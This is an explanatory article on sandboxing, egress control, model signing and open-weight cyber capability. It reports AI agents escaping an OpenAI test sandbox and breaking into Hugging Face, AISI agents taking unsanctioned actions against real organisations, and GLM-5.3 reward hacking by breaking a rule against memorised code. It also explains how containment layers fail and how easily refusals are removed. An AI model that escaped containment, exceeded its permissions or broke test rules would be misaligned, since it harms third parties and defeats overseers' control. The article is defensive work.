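# Sandboxing and infrastructure hardening for highly capable open-weight AI models

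## What is handed over when a model's weights are published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, are published for anyone to download, run and modify. Sandboxing means running a program in an environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and resources it can reach. Infrastructure hardening means removing weaknesses from computer systems before someone exploits them. Both practices predate language models, but they matter for open-weight models in particular because the strongest of these can now write working attacks on widely used software, and because developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

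The weights are a file of billions of numbers. They are enough to run the model, but they don't give it access to anyone's documents or network. That access comes from other software.

### From a prompt to an executed command

Suppose a programmer's calendar application shows every appointment an hour late after the clocks change. She runs an open-weight model on a rented server and asks it to find and fix the fault.

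Her request goes first to a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent (a model that can carry out actions) by passing it tools, files and results. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of tools such as "open a file" or "run a command", and the names of the files in the project. It sends the combined text to the server that holds the weights. The server then runs the trained model, a process called inference. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them to numbers and puts the numbers through a long series of multiplications with the weights. This produces a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one, appends it to the text and calculates again.

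After a few hundred rounds, the text contains a line, in a format the harness can recognise, that names a tool and gives a command to run the project's tests. A model's output is only text, so nothing has happened to the programmer's files yet. The harness picks out the line and passes the command to the operating system, which runs it with the harness's permissions. If the harness runs under the programmer's own account, a command can reach her other projects, her stored passwords and the internet. The harness adds the test results to the text, inference starts again, and the next command might change a line in a file. The loop ends when the output contains no further command.

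A sandbox isolates the step where the operating system executes the model's command, and no part of it comes with the weights. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini), a test by the security firm Hacktron, ran eight models in the same in-house harness to see how many real flaws each would find in one web application. The harness had no internet access, and its tools could only read code and write test scripts. These limits applied to all eight models, but they were part of the harness, so someone who downloads one of the open models doesn't get them.

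The same loop can be used to attack software as well as repair it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested both uses for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In one benchmark, the agent receives a code repository and a description of a fault, much like the programmer's. In another, ExploitBench, it receives a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It must then build the most powerful exploit it can, where an exploit is code that turns a flaw into an attack. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so none of the test questions passed through Z.ai's service.

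### Which controls end with a download

A company that offers a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells only the use of them. Every prompt and answer passes through its systems, so it can block certain prompts or answers with separate software, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and ban users. It can also update the model or the filters once somebody finds a way around them, or withdraw the model altogether. For example, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned and reported accounts that misused Claude after finding uses that could support biological weapons development.

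The developer can publish a corrected version of the model or delete the original files, but copies already downloaded to private machines keep running unchanged. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes this loss of control as permanent.

The effect of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is stored in the weights and is therefore published with them. But anyone who has the weights can alter them, and AISI says this training is often easy to reverse. Even without altering the weights, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the refusals of Z.ai's next model in at least 64% of their simulated attempts in an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

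The controls still apply wherever a company runs the model for others. Z.ai sells access to its models through its own service, where it can filter, log and ban just as Anthropic can. A hosting provider, which runs open-weight models for customers, can do the same. A user who dislikes those controls can run the weights elsewhere, though not on a laptop, because running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. An organisation that runs its own copy is responsible for access control, logging and monitoring, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out.

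The benefits of open weights that AISI lists include this permanence, since no provider can change or discontinue a model its users rely on, and the ability to keep private data on the user's own premises. Open weights also proved useful to Hugging Face in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its servers. When Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its investigation, their safeguards misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that the company turned to open-weight models instead.

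### What there is to harden

People use "hardening" for work on three different objects, and a measure that works well on one harm can be useless against another.

The deployer, meaning whoever runs the model, can put the agent in a sandbox, restrict which outside addresses it may contact and keep passwords out of its reach. These measures address accidents, meaning damage that nobody asked the agent to do. In the calendar example, the agent might delete the wrong folder, or make the tests pass by rewriting them. Written instructions are weak protection here. The security firm Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from outputting code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A limit that the operating system enforces doesn't depend on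 the model following instructions. Reuters, in *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*, counted at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get round restrictions by agents built on Chinese models, with no evidence that any had independently escaped its operators' control.

A developer can harden the model itself through training. Training is best suited to preventing hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, the programmer's agent might open a stranger's bug report that contains an instruction to send her passwords somewhere. CAISI tests for this in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Against attacks that an automated system kept refining, it held out longer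 than the other open models in the test but not as long as the closed American ones. So training helps, and a sandbox limits the damage when training fails.

Training does far less against deliberate misuse than against hijacking, because it relies on the deployer wanting to keep the model's safeguards. A deployer who fears hijacking does want to keep them, but one who wants to attack a bank has the weights and every reason to remove the model's refusals. The sandbox fails for the same reason, since the attacker owns the machine and decides what the agent may reach.

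The remaining measure is to repair the software that everyone else runs, such as browsers, operating systems and routers, and it is the only one that works without the attacker's cooperation. It is also by far the largest job, and the fixes have to reach users before models like GLM-5.3 can turn them into attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users.

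### How capable the open models are

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities.

The advance was fast as well as large. GLM-5.3 came about two months after GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the two models share the same base. Every gain came from post-training, in which a developer trains an existing base model further on chosen tasks. The card calls the cyber skill "emergent" and says it grew faster than Z.ai had expected. "Emergent" slightly overstates it, since Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically on cyber tasks.

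The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview drew the most attention, because Anthropic had restricted that model to selected defenders in April over its ability to build complete exploits unaided. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced an end-to-end exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of six. A second, internal Anthropic benchmark measures how often a model takes full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Tom's Hardware reports 0% for two other open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

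A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, was given public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability, and combined them into a working exploit. This took only 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of model work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

All these exploit counts come from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has called for tighter regulation. But CAISI, which does not sell models, also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then.

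GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at writing a single exploit but well behind the best closed models at running a whole campaign. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen scenarios drawn from real incidents, in which it had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It refused none and completed three at least once each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, Reuters reports, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* gives a closed-model result of twelve out of twelve. The scenarios weren't identical, so the size of the gap means little, but the closed models clearly did better. At the end of October 2026, GLM-5.3's three completed scenarios were still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

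### How far behind, and why the answers differ

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones matters because it is the time defenders have with a capability before attackers can obtain it without safeguards. Several groups have measured this lag on cyber tasks, using different methods.

In July 2026, AISI matched open models to closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. It made this comparison on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and separately on simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete.

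CAISI combines several benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solved. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. CAISI then looks for the earlier closed model with a similar score.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the research institute Epoch AI's index of cyber skill to compare GLM-5.3 with closed models over time. Lyptus Research instead measured the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks and ten security professionals.

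| Measured by | Open model | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined benchmark score | About 4 months |
| CAISI, via Reuters | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, via The Decoder | Open models as a group | Length of task in human time | About 5.7 months |

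The lag estimates differ partly because the tasks differ. AISI found lags of both four and nearly seven months for the same model, with the longer lag on longer operations, which fits what Irregular found for GLM-5.3. AISI treats its network result as the weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking. Release dates also make the estimates somewhat coarser. When an open model is compared with a particular closed model, a slightly lower score can mean that it matches only the previous release, which adds months to the estimated lag.

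CAISI puts GLM-5.3 four months behind the top closed models and Epoch puts it six to seven months behind, but most of this disagreement disappears if Epoch's lag is counted from the date Epoch reported it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, found that the best open model scores about the same as the top closed ones "from 6-7 months ago", which means between late March and late April. Four months before GLM-5.3's release at the end of August is also late April. The dates matter because April was the month of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If Epoch's lag were instead counted from GLM-5.3's release, the match would fall in late January or February, before those jumps, and the two bodies would disagree about whether any open model has yet made the jump. Any lag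 measured at release grows by a month every month until somebody publishes a better open model.

Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but fell significantly short of it on CAISI's own unpublished software benchmark. Memorization is one likely cause. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws planted in open-source code, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the gap is uncertain. AISI, by contrast, says it probably underrated open models slightly, because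 it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

A model's lag in general ability is not a reliable guide to its lag in cyber ability. Epoch AI estimates that the general lag has averaged four months since January 2026, which is shorter than its estimate of the cyber lag. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the general lag was longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed the model about eight months behind overall. AISI placed it only five months behind on short cyber tasks.

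For anyone planning repairs, four months, the shorter end of the range, is the safer assumption. Open models lag least on single exploits, and an attacker with one good exploit can carry out the rest of the campaign by hand. AISI cautions that a lag measured on past models does not predict how quickly open models will repeat the next jump in capability.

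## How a sandbox contains an AI agent, and how strong it must be

A sandbox for an AI agent combines several barriers because each stops only some kinds of harm. One example is OpenShell, an open-source program from the chip company NVIDIA for running agents in isolation. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes each control, its default setting, and the risk of loosening it.

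According to NVIDIA, OpenShell works with open and closed models and has four parts. The agent runs inside a sandbox. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks whatever the agent tries to send over the network. A gateway creates and deletes sandboxes and manages their rules. A policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a set of rules stays within the operator's limits. If it doesn't, the prover produces an example of an action that would exceed those limits.

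### Files and system calls

To open a file, start another program or send data, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The innermost layer of a sandbox makes the kernel reject some of these calls.

OpenShell restricts the agent with two features of the Linux kernel, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock limits which files the agent can reach. By default, the agent can read the system folders, read and change its working folder and a temporary folder, and reach almost nothing else. Seccomp filters system calls and blocks those that would load new code into the kernel or read another program's memory. The agent also runs as an ordinary user, and OpenShell doesn't let anyone configure it to run as the administrator. These restrictions take effect before the agent starts, and the operator can change them only by destroying the sandbox and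 creating a new one.

With these restrictions, the agent can't read passwords stored elsewhere on the machine or replace system programs, but it can still ruin the files it is supposed to work on. Operators can also get less protection than they asked for. OpenShell won't start the agent without a minimum set of file restrictions, but if it can't apply some of the operator's additional rules, it logs a serious warning and starts the agent anyway. To make it stop instead, operators have to choose a stricter setting.

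### Containers and virtual machines

The kernel still carries out every system call the filter permits, and kernels have bugs. How much a kernel bug matters depends on whether the agent shares its kernel with anything else.

A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files, running programs and network settings, but all the containers on a computer (the host) use the same kernel. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, from nicolas-dorriere.fr, points out that a kernel bug in any permitted system call is therefore a bug in the host. An agent that exploits such a bug may be able to reach everything else on that computer.

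A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which the processor's hardware isolates from the host's kernel. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only the simulated computer. To get further, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), which exposes far fewer operations to attack than a full kernel does. The protection isn't absolute, because all the customers on one machine still depend on the same hypervisor and hardware, as the diagrams in Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* show.

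Virtual machines used to start much more slowly than containers. A microVM is a virtual machine with only the few simulated devices that a program needs, and the field guide says that by 2026 one could start quickly enough to feel like a container. Operators can also save and restore its state, so they can reset the sandbox after each task with almost no overhead.

| | Container | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
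| Kernel | Shared with the host and its other containers | Its own |
| What an escape usually takes | One flaw in the shared kernel or the container software | A flaw in the hypervisor, often after one in the microVM's own kernel |
| Start-up | Fast | Now close to a container's |
| Cost | Little beyond the program itself | Memory for a second kernel, and a host that supports virtualization |
| Network connection in OpenShell | Switched off, apart from a private channel to the supervisor | No network device, only a private channel to the supervisor |

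A third design, gVisor, comes between these two. It puts a separate program between the agent and the host kernel. This program handles the agent's system calls itself and makes only a small set of its own to the host.

OpenShell can use either containers or microVMs, and NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* says that the operator's commands are the same for both. The microVM is the better default for an agent built on a strong open model, because microVMs have become easier to use while models have become better at attacking kernels. ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must turn 898 real vulnerabilities into working exploits, includes flaws in the Linux kernel. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the ExploitGym paper as finding that leading agents already exploit some kernel components. A microVM need not slow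 the model down either. The model's calculations need graphics chips, but the agent's commands usually don't, so the weights can run on one machine and the sandbox on another.

### The network and the keys

Egress control limits which outside addresses a program in the sandbox can contact. OpenShell blocks all of them by default. Each rule the operator adds specifies an address, a port (a numbered channel on the receiving machine) and the programs that may use them, and OpenShell allows a connection only if all three match. It also takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each permitted program on first use and denies the connection if the file later changes. This prevents an agent from gaining a permitted program's access by overwriting it with its own code.

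Every address on the list is still a way for data to leave, because an agent that can fetch data from a website can usually send data to it too. OpenShell can narrow this by inspecting individual requests, so that an agent can read from a site but not post to it. However, the supervisor applies no rules to individual requests unless the operator specifies which protocol the site uses. Even then, the default mode, "audit", only logs violations and forwards the requests anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode, because untested rules can break the agent's work, and then switching to "enforce" to block violations.

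Agents often need a key to use an outside service, such as the code-sharing site GitHub. If the key is inside the sandbox, a hijacked agent can send it to an attacker. OpenShell gives the agent a meaningless placeholder instead. The supervisor swaps in the real key as a request leaves the sandbox, but only if the operator has approved the destination service for that key. This prevents theft of the key but not misuse. If the key and the rules both permit changes to a repository, the agent can still make harmful changes.

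### Limits, logs and a way to stop

Resource limits cap the processor time, memory, storage and number of processes that a sandbox can use. They keep a runaway program from freezing the machine or running up a bill, but they don't stop harmful work that stays within them. A time limit also restricts how long an agent can look for weaknesses in its sandbox. Z.ai allowed up to six hours per task in some of its coding tests, according to the *GLM-5.3* model card, but a small repair needs far less time. The deployer has to limit the model's calculations separately, on the server that holds the weights.

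Logging doesn't stop an agent from doing anything, but it gives the operator a chance to notice that something is wrong, provided that someone reads the log and the agent can't edit it. OpenShell records every denied connection with its destination, the program that attempted it and the reason it was denied. An operator can send these records to a company's central security monitoring.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop the agent from outside the sandbox, because the agent could disable a stop command that ran inside it, even by accident. In OpenShell, deleting a sandbox stops all its processes and removes the credentials it was using, according to NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*. Deleting the sandbox doesn't recover data that has already left it or stop programs the agent has started on other machines.

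### One repair and its permissions

The programmer with the faulty calendar application can now decide what her agent may do. Suppose the repair needs a package (ready-made software) with up-to-date time-zone rules. The harness runs inside the sandbox, and the open model runs on a separate server. In the table below, the rows on files and outside websites follow examples in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, while the figures for processor, memory and time are illustrative.

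| Resource | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Read and change | The faulty code is here |
| Temporary folder | Read and change | Tests create short-lived files |
| System folders | Read only | Programs need them to run |
| Stored passwords and other projects | None | The repair doesn't need them |
| Python package index | Only for the installers pip and uv | To install the time-zone package |
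| GitHub | Read only, and only for GitHub's own command-line tool | To read the bug report |
| Model server | Only for the harness | To obtain the next command |
| Any other address | Denied unless the programmer approves it | Nobody has foreseen a need |
| GitHub key | Placeholder inside, real key outside | The agent can use the key but can't copy it |
| Processor, memory and time | 4 cores, 8 GB, 2 hours | Ample for a small repair |
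| Stop command | Programmer only, from outside | The agent must not be able to block it |

The agent reads the bug report, installs the package, changes two lines of code and runs the tests. One test fails, because it tries to download a list of public holidays from a website that isn't in the table. The request goes like this:

1. The test program asks for a connection. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the request goes to the supervisor.
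2. The supervisor looks for a rule that matches the website, the port and the program. It finds none and returns an error.
3. The refusal goes into the log, with the website, the program and the reason "no matching network policy".
4. The harness adds the error to the model's text, as it does with any failed command. The model might next suggest using a stored copy of the list, or trying another website, in which case the supervisor makes the same check again.
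5. OpenShell shows the blocked request to the programmer, who can approve it or leave it blocked.

If she approves, the new rule takes effect without a restart and lasts until she destroys the sandbox, so a hurried approval widens the agent's access for the rest of the job. A stored copy of the holiday list would be safer. If the test needs the website itself, she can allow read-only access. NVIDIA's tutorial demonstrates this on GitHub, where the supervisor allows a request for data and then blocks an attempt to create a bug report on the same site.

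Human approval is a weak barrier on its own. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe a coding assistant whose makers treated a user's request for help as consent to everything the agent then did. The researchers, from IBM, found that outsiders could write instructions that the agent would read but that were hidden from the human reviewer.

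The sandbox doesn't check the repair either. The changed code and the new package will run in the real calendar application, outside the sandbox, where none of the permissions in the table apply. Somebody has to read the two changed lines and decide whether to trust the package.

### Why written instructions aren't enough

An instruction cannot guarantee that an agent stays in the project folder and contacts only the package index, though it would be much simpler than a sandbox. The model processes the instruction as text along with everything else it reads, and that text makes some outputs more or less likely without ruling any out. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that text the agent reads later can override a security instruction.

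GLM-5.3 broke Irregular's ban on memorised code without any outsider trying to make it. Help Net Security reports that Irregular regards this as reward hacking, meaning the model produced the expected answer by breaking a rule the test depended on. Irregular also warned that rewarding such answers in training may strengthen the behaviour. Z.ai seems to have had a similar concern, since one of its coding tests used both fixed rules and a second model to catch forbidden downloads.

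A sandbox couldn't have enforced Irregular's rule, because the memorised code was in the weights and the model needed no file or website to get it. But the result shows that an instruction does little to guarantee compliance, so the sandbox should enforce any rule it can, such as a ban on contacting other websites.

Isolation also survives changes to the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that fine-tuning (training a finished model further) removes controls inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. The calendar agent's file permissions would be the same even if the programmer had downloaded a version of the model that someone else had altered.

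Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to a user of an operating system. The kernel checks what each user may do rather than relying on users to behave well. When the researchers tested four popular agents, several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the software that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the software that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message software could bypass the file controls.

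One of the four was NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product that adds its own controls to OpenShell's, so NVIDIA's documentation shouldn't be the only evidence for how well the design works. The design has also changed since an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, which placed the supervisor inside the sandbox with the agent. The current documentation places it outside, which should in principle make the supervisor harder for an agent to tamper with.

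### What happened in July 2026

Two organisations with extensive security expertise lost control of agents in the same month. Both were testing closed models with misuse safeguards reduced or switched off.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. The only deliberate opening was an internal company server through which the models could install packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past these controls, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. Its aim seems to have been narrow, since the models took solutions to the test from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the models used a substantial amount of compute to get out, so a tighter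 compute limit might have stopped them or at least drawn attention sooner.

The second incident was at AISI, whose agents attempted 122 runs of a cyber evaluation from 25 to 28 July. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's statement that the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knows of no real-world harm. CPO Magazine reports that in some cases only the target's own defences prevented harm.

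Isolation failed at OpenAI, whereas AISI had given its agents internet access for the test. The AISI agents could therefore reach real organisations without breaking out of anything. A stronger container or a better hypervisor wouldn't have helped, but egress control that allowed traffic only to the test's own targets would have.

The same difference appears at a third company, Modal Labs, which rents out sandboxes. OpenAI's agents also used some of these during the incident. Adversa AI, citing Reuters, says that one of Modal's customers had left them open for anyone on the internet to run code in, but that the isolation between them and the rest of Modal held.

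AISI's figures are also a rough guide to what agents do with internet access and no misuse filters, which is how a careless deployer might run an open model. The rate for ordinary office or coding work is probably much lower than one in twelve, since AISI had asked its agents to solve a hacking challenge, but a coding agent that does thousands of tasks could still cause trouble.

An off switch is of little use until someone notices that it is needed. AISI's security team contained the incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

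### Did OpenAI just have a weak sandbox?

After the OpenAI incident, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that an open-weight model from 2025, in a harness built for testing network defences, could escape this kind of sandbox and hack most networks. He said the incident was "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes", in a remark that Willison (2026) published the day after OpenAI's disclosure.

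There is a good case that OpenAI's sandbox was too weak. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, a technology chief at the security company LangGuard AI, who called the agents' access to the package server "entirely unnecessary". In its technical report, OpenAI lists as a lesson that security controls must be robust and independent of one another, which suggests that its own controls hadn't met that standard.

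Ptacek is also right that the harness matters. Iozzo reports in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that a good harness closed most of the gap between open models and Anthropic's Opus in finding bugs. But Iozzo was writing after the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, about open models that included GLM-5.1. Finding a bug is also easier than building an attack from it.

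The evidence on building attacks does not support his view. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. Every other combination of model and harness succeeded on fewer than 15. Those combinations included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models from 2026, so an open model from 2025 is unlikely to do much better. OpenAI says that its agents exploited previously unknown flaws to leave the sandbox and to enter Hugging Face, and such flaws are harder to use than the known ones in ExploitGym.

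Open models also seem to lag behind closed ones in long, multi-stage attacks. Irregular first saw a model carry out this kind of attack with GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did best on short, self-contained tasks. The later GLM-5.3 completed only three of thirteen long scenarios.

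These results don't settle the question, because benchmarks give a model a fixed harness and a limited budget, and Ptacek argues that someone could build a better harness. Parts of the July attack may also have needed little skill. The agents used credentials that other organisations had left exposed and open sandboxes at Modal, both of which a much weaker model with a good scanner might have found. A fair test would run an open model from 2025, in the best available harness, in a copy of OpenAI's test environment.

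On present evidence, the incident required both a weak sandbox and a very capable model. The question about 2025 models matters less to someone deploying GLM-5.3, which is far more capable than they were. If Ptacek is right, deployers have needed strong sandboxes since 2025, and even if he is wrong, they need them about now. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks, so models as capable as those OpenAI was testing in July 2026 could be available for download between November 2026 and February 2027. It may take somewhat longer, because the usual estimates of the lag count from a model's release, and the main model in the incident was unreleased.

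### How strong is strong enough

A sandbox must be strong enough to contain the agent inside it, and the harm from an escape depends on what the agent can then reach. For a weak model that might delete the wrong folder, file restrictions and a container are enough. A model that can exploit kernels needs a boundary that doesn't depend on a shared kernel, and the host machine should hold only what its owner is willing to lose.

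Adding layers helps only if they fail independently. Two independent barriers that each stop 99 out of 100 escape attempts will together let through one in 10,000. But if both depend on the same kernel, a single kernel flaw may defeat both, leaving the odds close to one in 100. This is why the current version of OpenShell checks connections in the supervisor and also removes the sandbox's direct route to the network. NVIDIA warns operators not to disable this network restriction, even though the supervisor checks the same traffic.

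Even a success rate of one in 10,000 attempts may be too high. An agent can make attempts quickly and cheaply, and Hugging Face counted many thousands of actions during the July attack. At that rate, 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent either finds a flaw or doesn't, but the calculation shows why limits on time and computing matter, and why an operator should treat a run of refused connections as an alarm.

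The calendar agent's permissions let packages in, which leaves the same kind of opening that OpenAI's sandbox had. With a model as capable as GLM-5.3, the programmer could close that opening fairly easily by installing the time-zone package herself, starting the agent in a microVM that can reach only the model server, and copying the changed files out at the end. If the agent needs another package, it has to wait for her. This is a minor inconvenience for most repairs, but it would be a nuisance for an agent that builds whole applications.

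Testing the hacking ability of a strong model with reduced refusals requires a much stronger sandbox. The July incidents suggest that it needs a separate network with no path to the internet or to production systems, and monitoring that still works after the first barrier fails. It would also help if the people watching the alerts had the authority to stop the test.

All of this assumes that the deployer wants the agent contained. Ansari rated twenty ways of controlling models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for fifteen, but that the controls were adequate only when the deployer cooperated and the user had low to medium capability. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

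### Who supplies the sandbox

Paying for a closed model doesn't usually solve this problem, because a customer who connects the model to their own harness still runs its commands on their own machine. The vendor's filters may block a suspicious request, but they don't control which folders a command can open on the customer's machine.

Vendors do more for their own coding tools. OpenAI built a Windows sandbox for its coding agent Codex that controls file access and restricts network use, according to signal-ia-rouge (2026), a news digest. Other companies sell or give away sandboxes that work with many agents. Docker has one that can wrap any agent, Modal rents out sandboxes in the cloud, and NVIDIA lists Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot among the agents that can run inside OpenShell. Those three agents come from companies that sell access to closed models, and a customer who wants OpenShell's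 protection has to install it and write the rules.

Commercial agent platforms have also left this work to their users. Eykholt and colleagues tested two proprietary agent products in 2025, one of which ran on open models that the company hosted itself. Both ran agents in containers with too little isolation. One of the products, a platform for building agents, imposed few restrictions because its makers assumed users would add safeguards before deploying their agents.

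These examples suggest that open and closed models differ much less in how they are isolated than in their misuse controls, though the examples aren't a survey of the market. With either kind, the deployer usually has to choose and configure the sandbox. The software can be free, and NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies* gives instructions for running a coding agent in OpenShell with a model on the user's own hardware. The deployer mainly has to put in time. If the agent needs a folder that the policy doesn't allow, it gets a "permission denied" error, and the deployer has to correct the policy and create the sandbox again.

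## Checking the model file and securing the server that runs it

The sandbox in the calendar example restricts the agent's commands, but the weights run outside it on a separate model server, and the programmer has so far trusted them without checking. Suppose her firm now wants to run an open model permanently for all its staff. The file goes from the developer to a public repository, often through someone who compresses or fine-tunes it, and then to the firm's own inference server, which answers requests from the firm's applications. At each step someone could alter the file or access the firm's data, and a check that works at one step can be useless at the next.

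### Hashes and signatures

The developer has to give others a way to recognise the model file, and can do so by publishing its cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. After downloading the file, the firm can calculate its hash, and if this matches the published one, the two files are identical.

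But an attacker who takes over the developer's page can replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature lets the firm detect the replacement. The developer signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and hands out a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one. The firm has to get the public key from somewhere other than the model's page, or the attacker could replace the key too.

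A model usually consists of many files. NVIDIA lists the hash of each one, including the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and signs the whole list once, so an attacker can't get around the signature by replacing a smaller file instead of the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes signing as a general basis for trust between model producers and users.

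A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed these files. It remains valid even if an intruder altered the weights before the signing or the developer trained in unwanted behavior. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers at F5 Labs said of Chinese open models that most developers don't disclose their training data, and that users have no guarantee that nobody interfered with the training.

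### The repository and the copies

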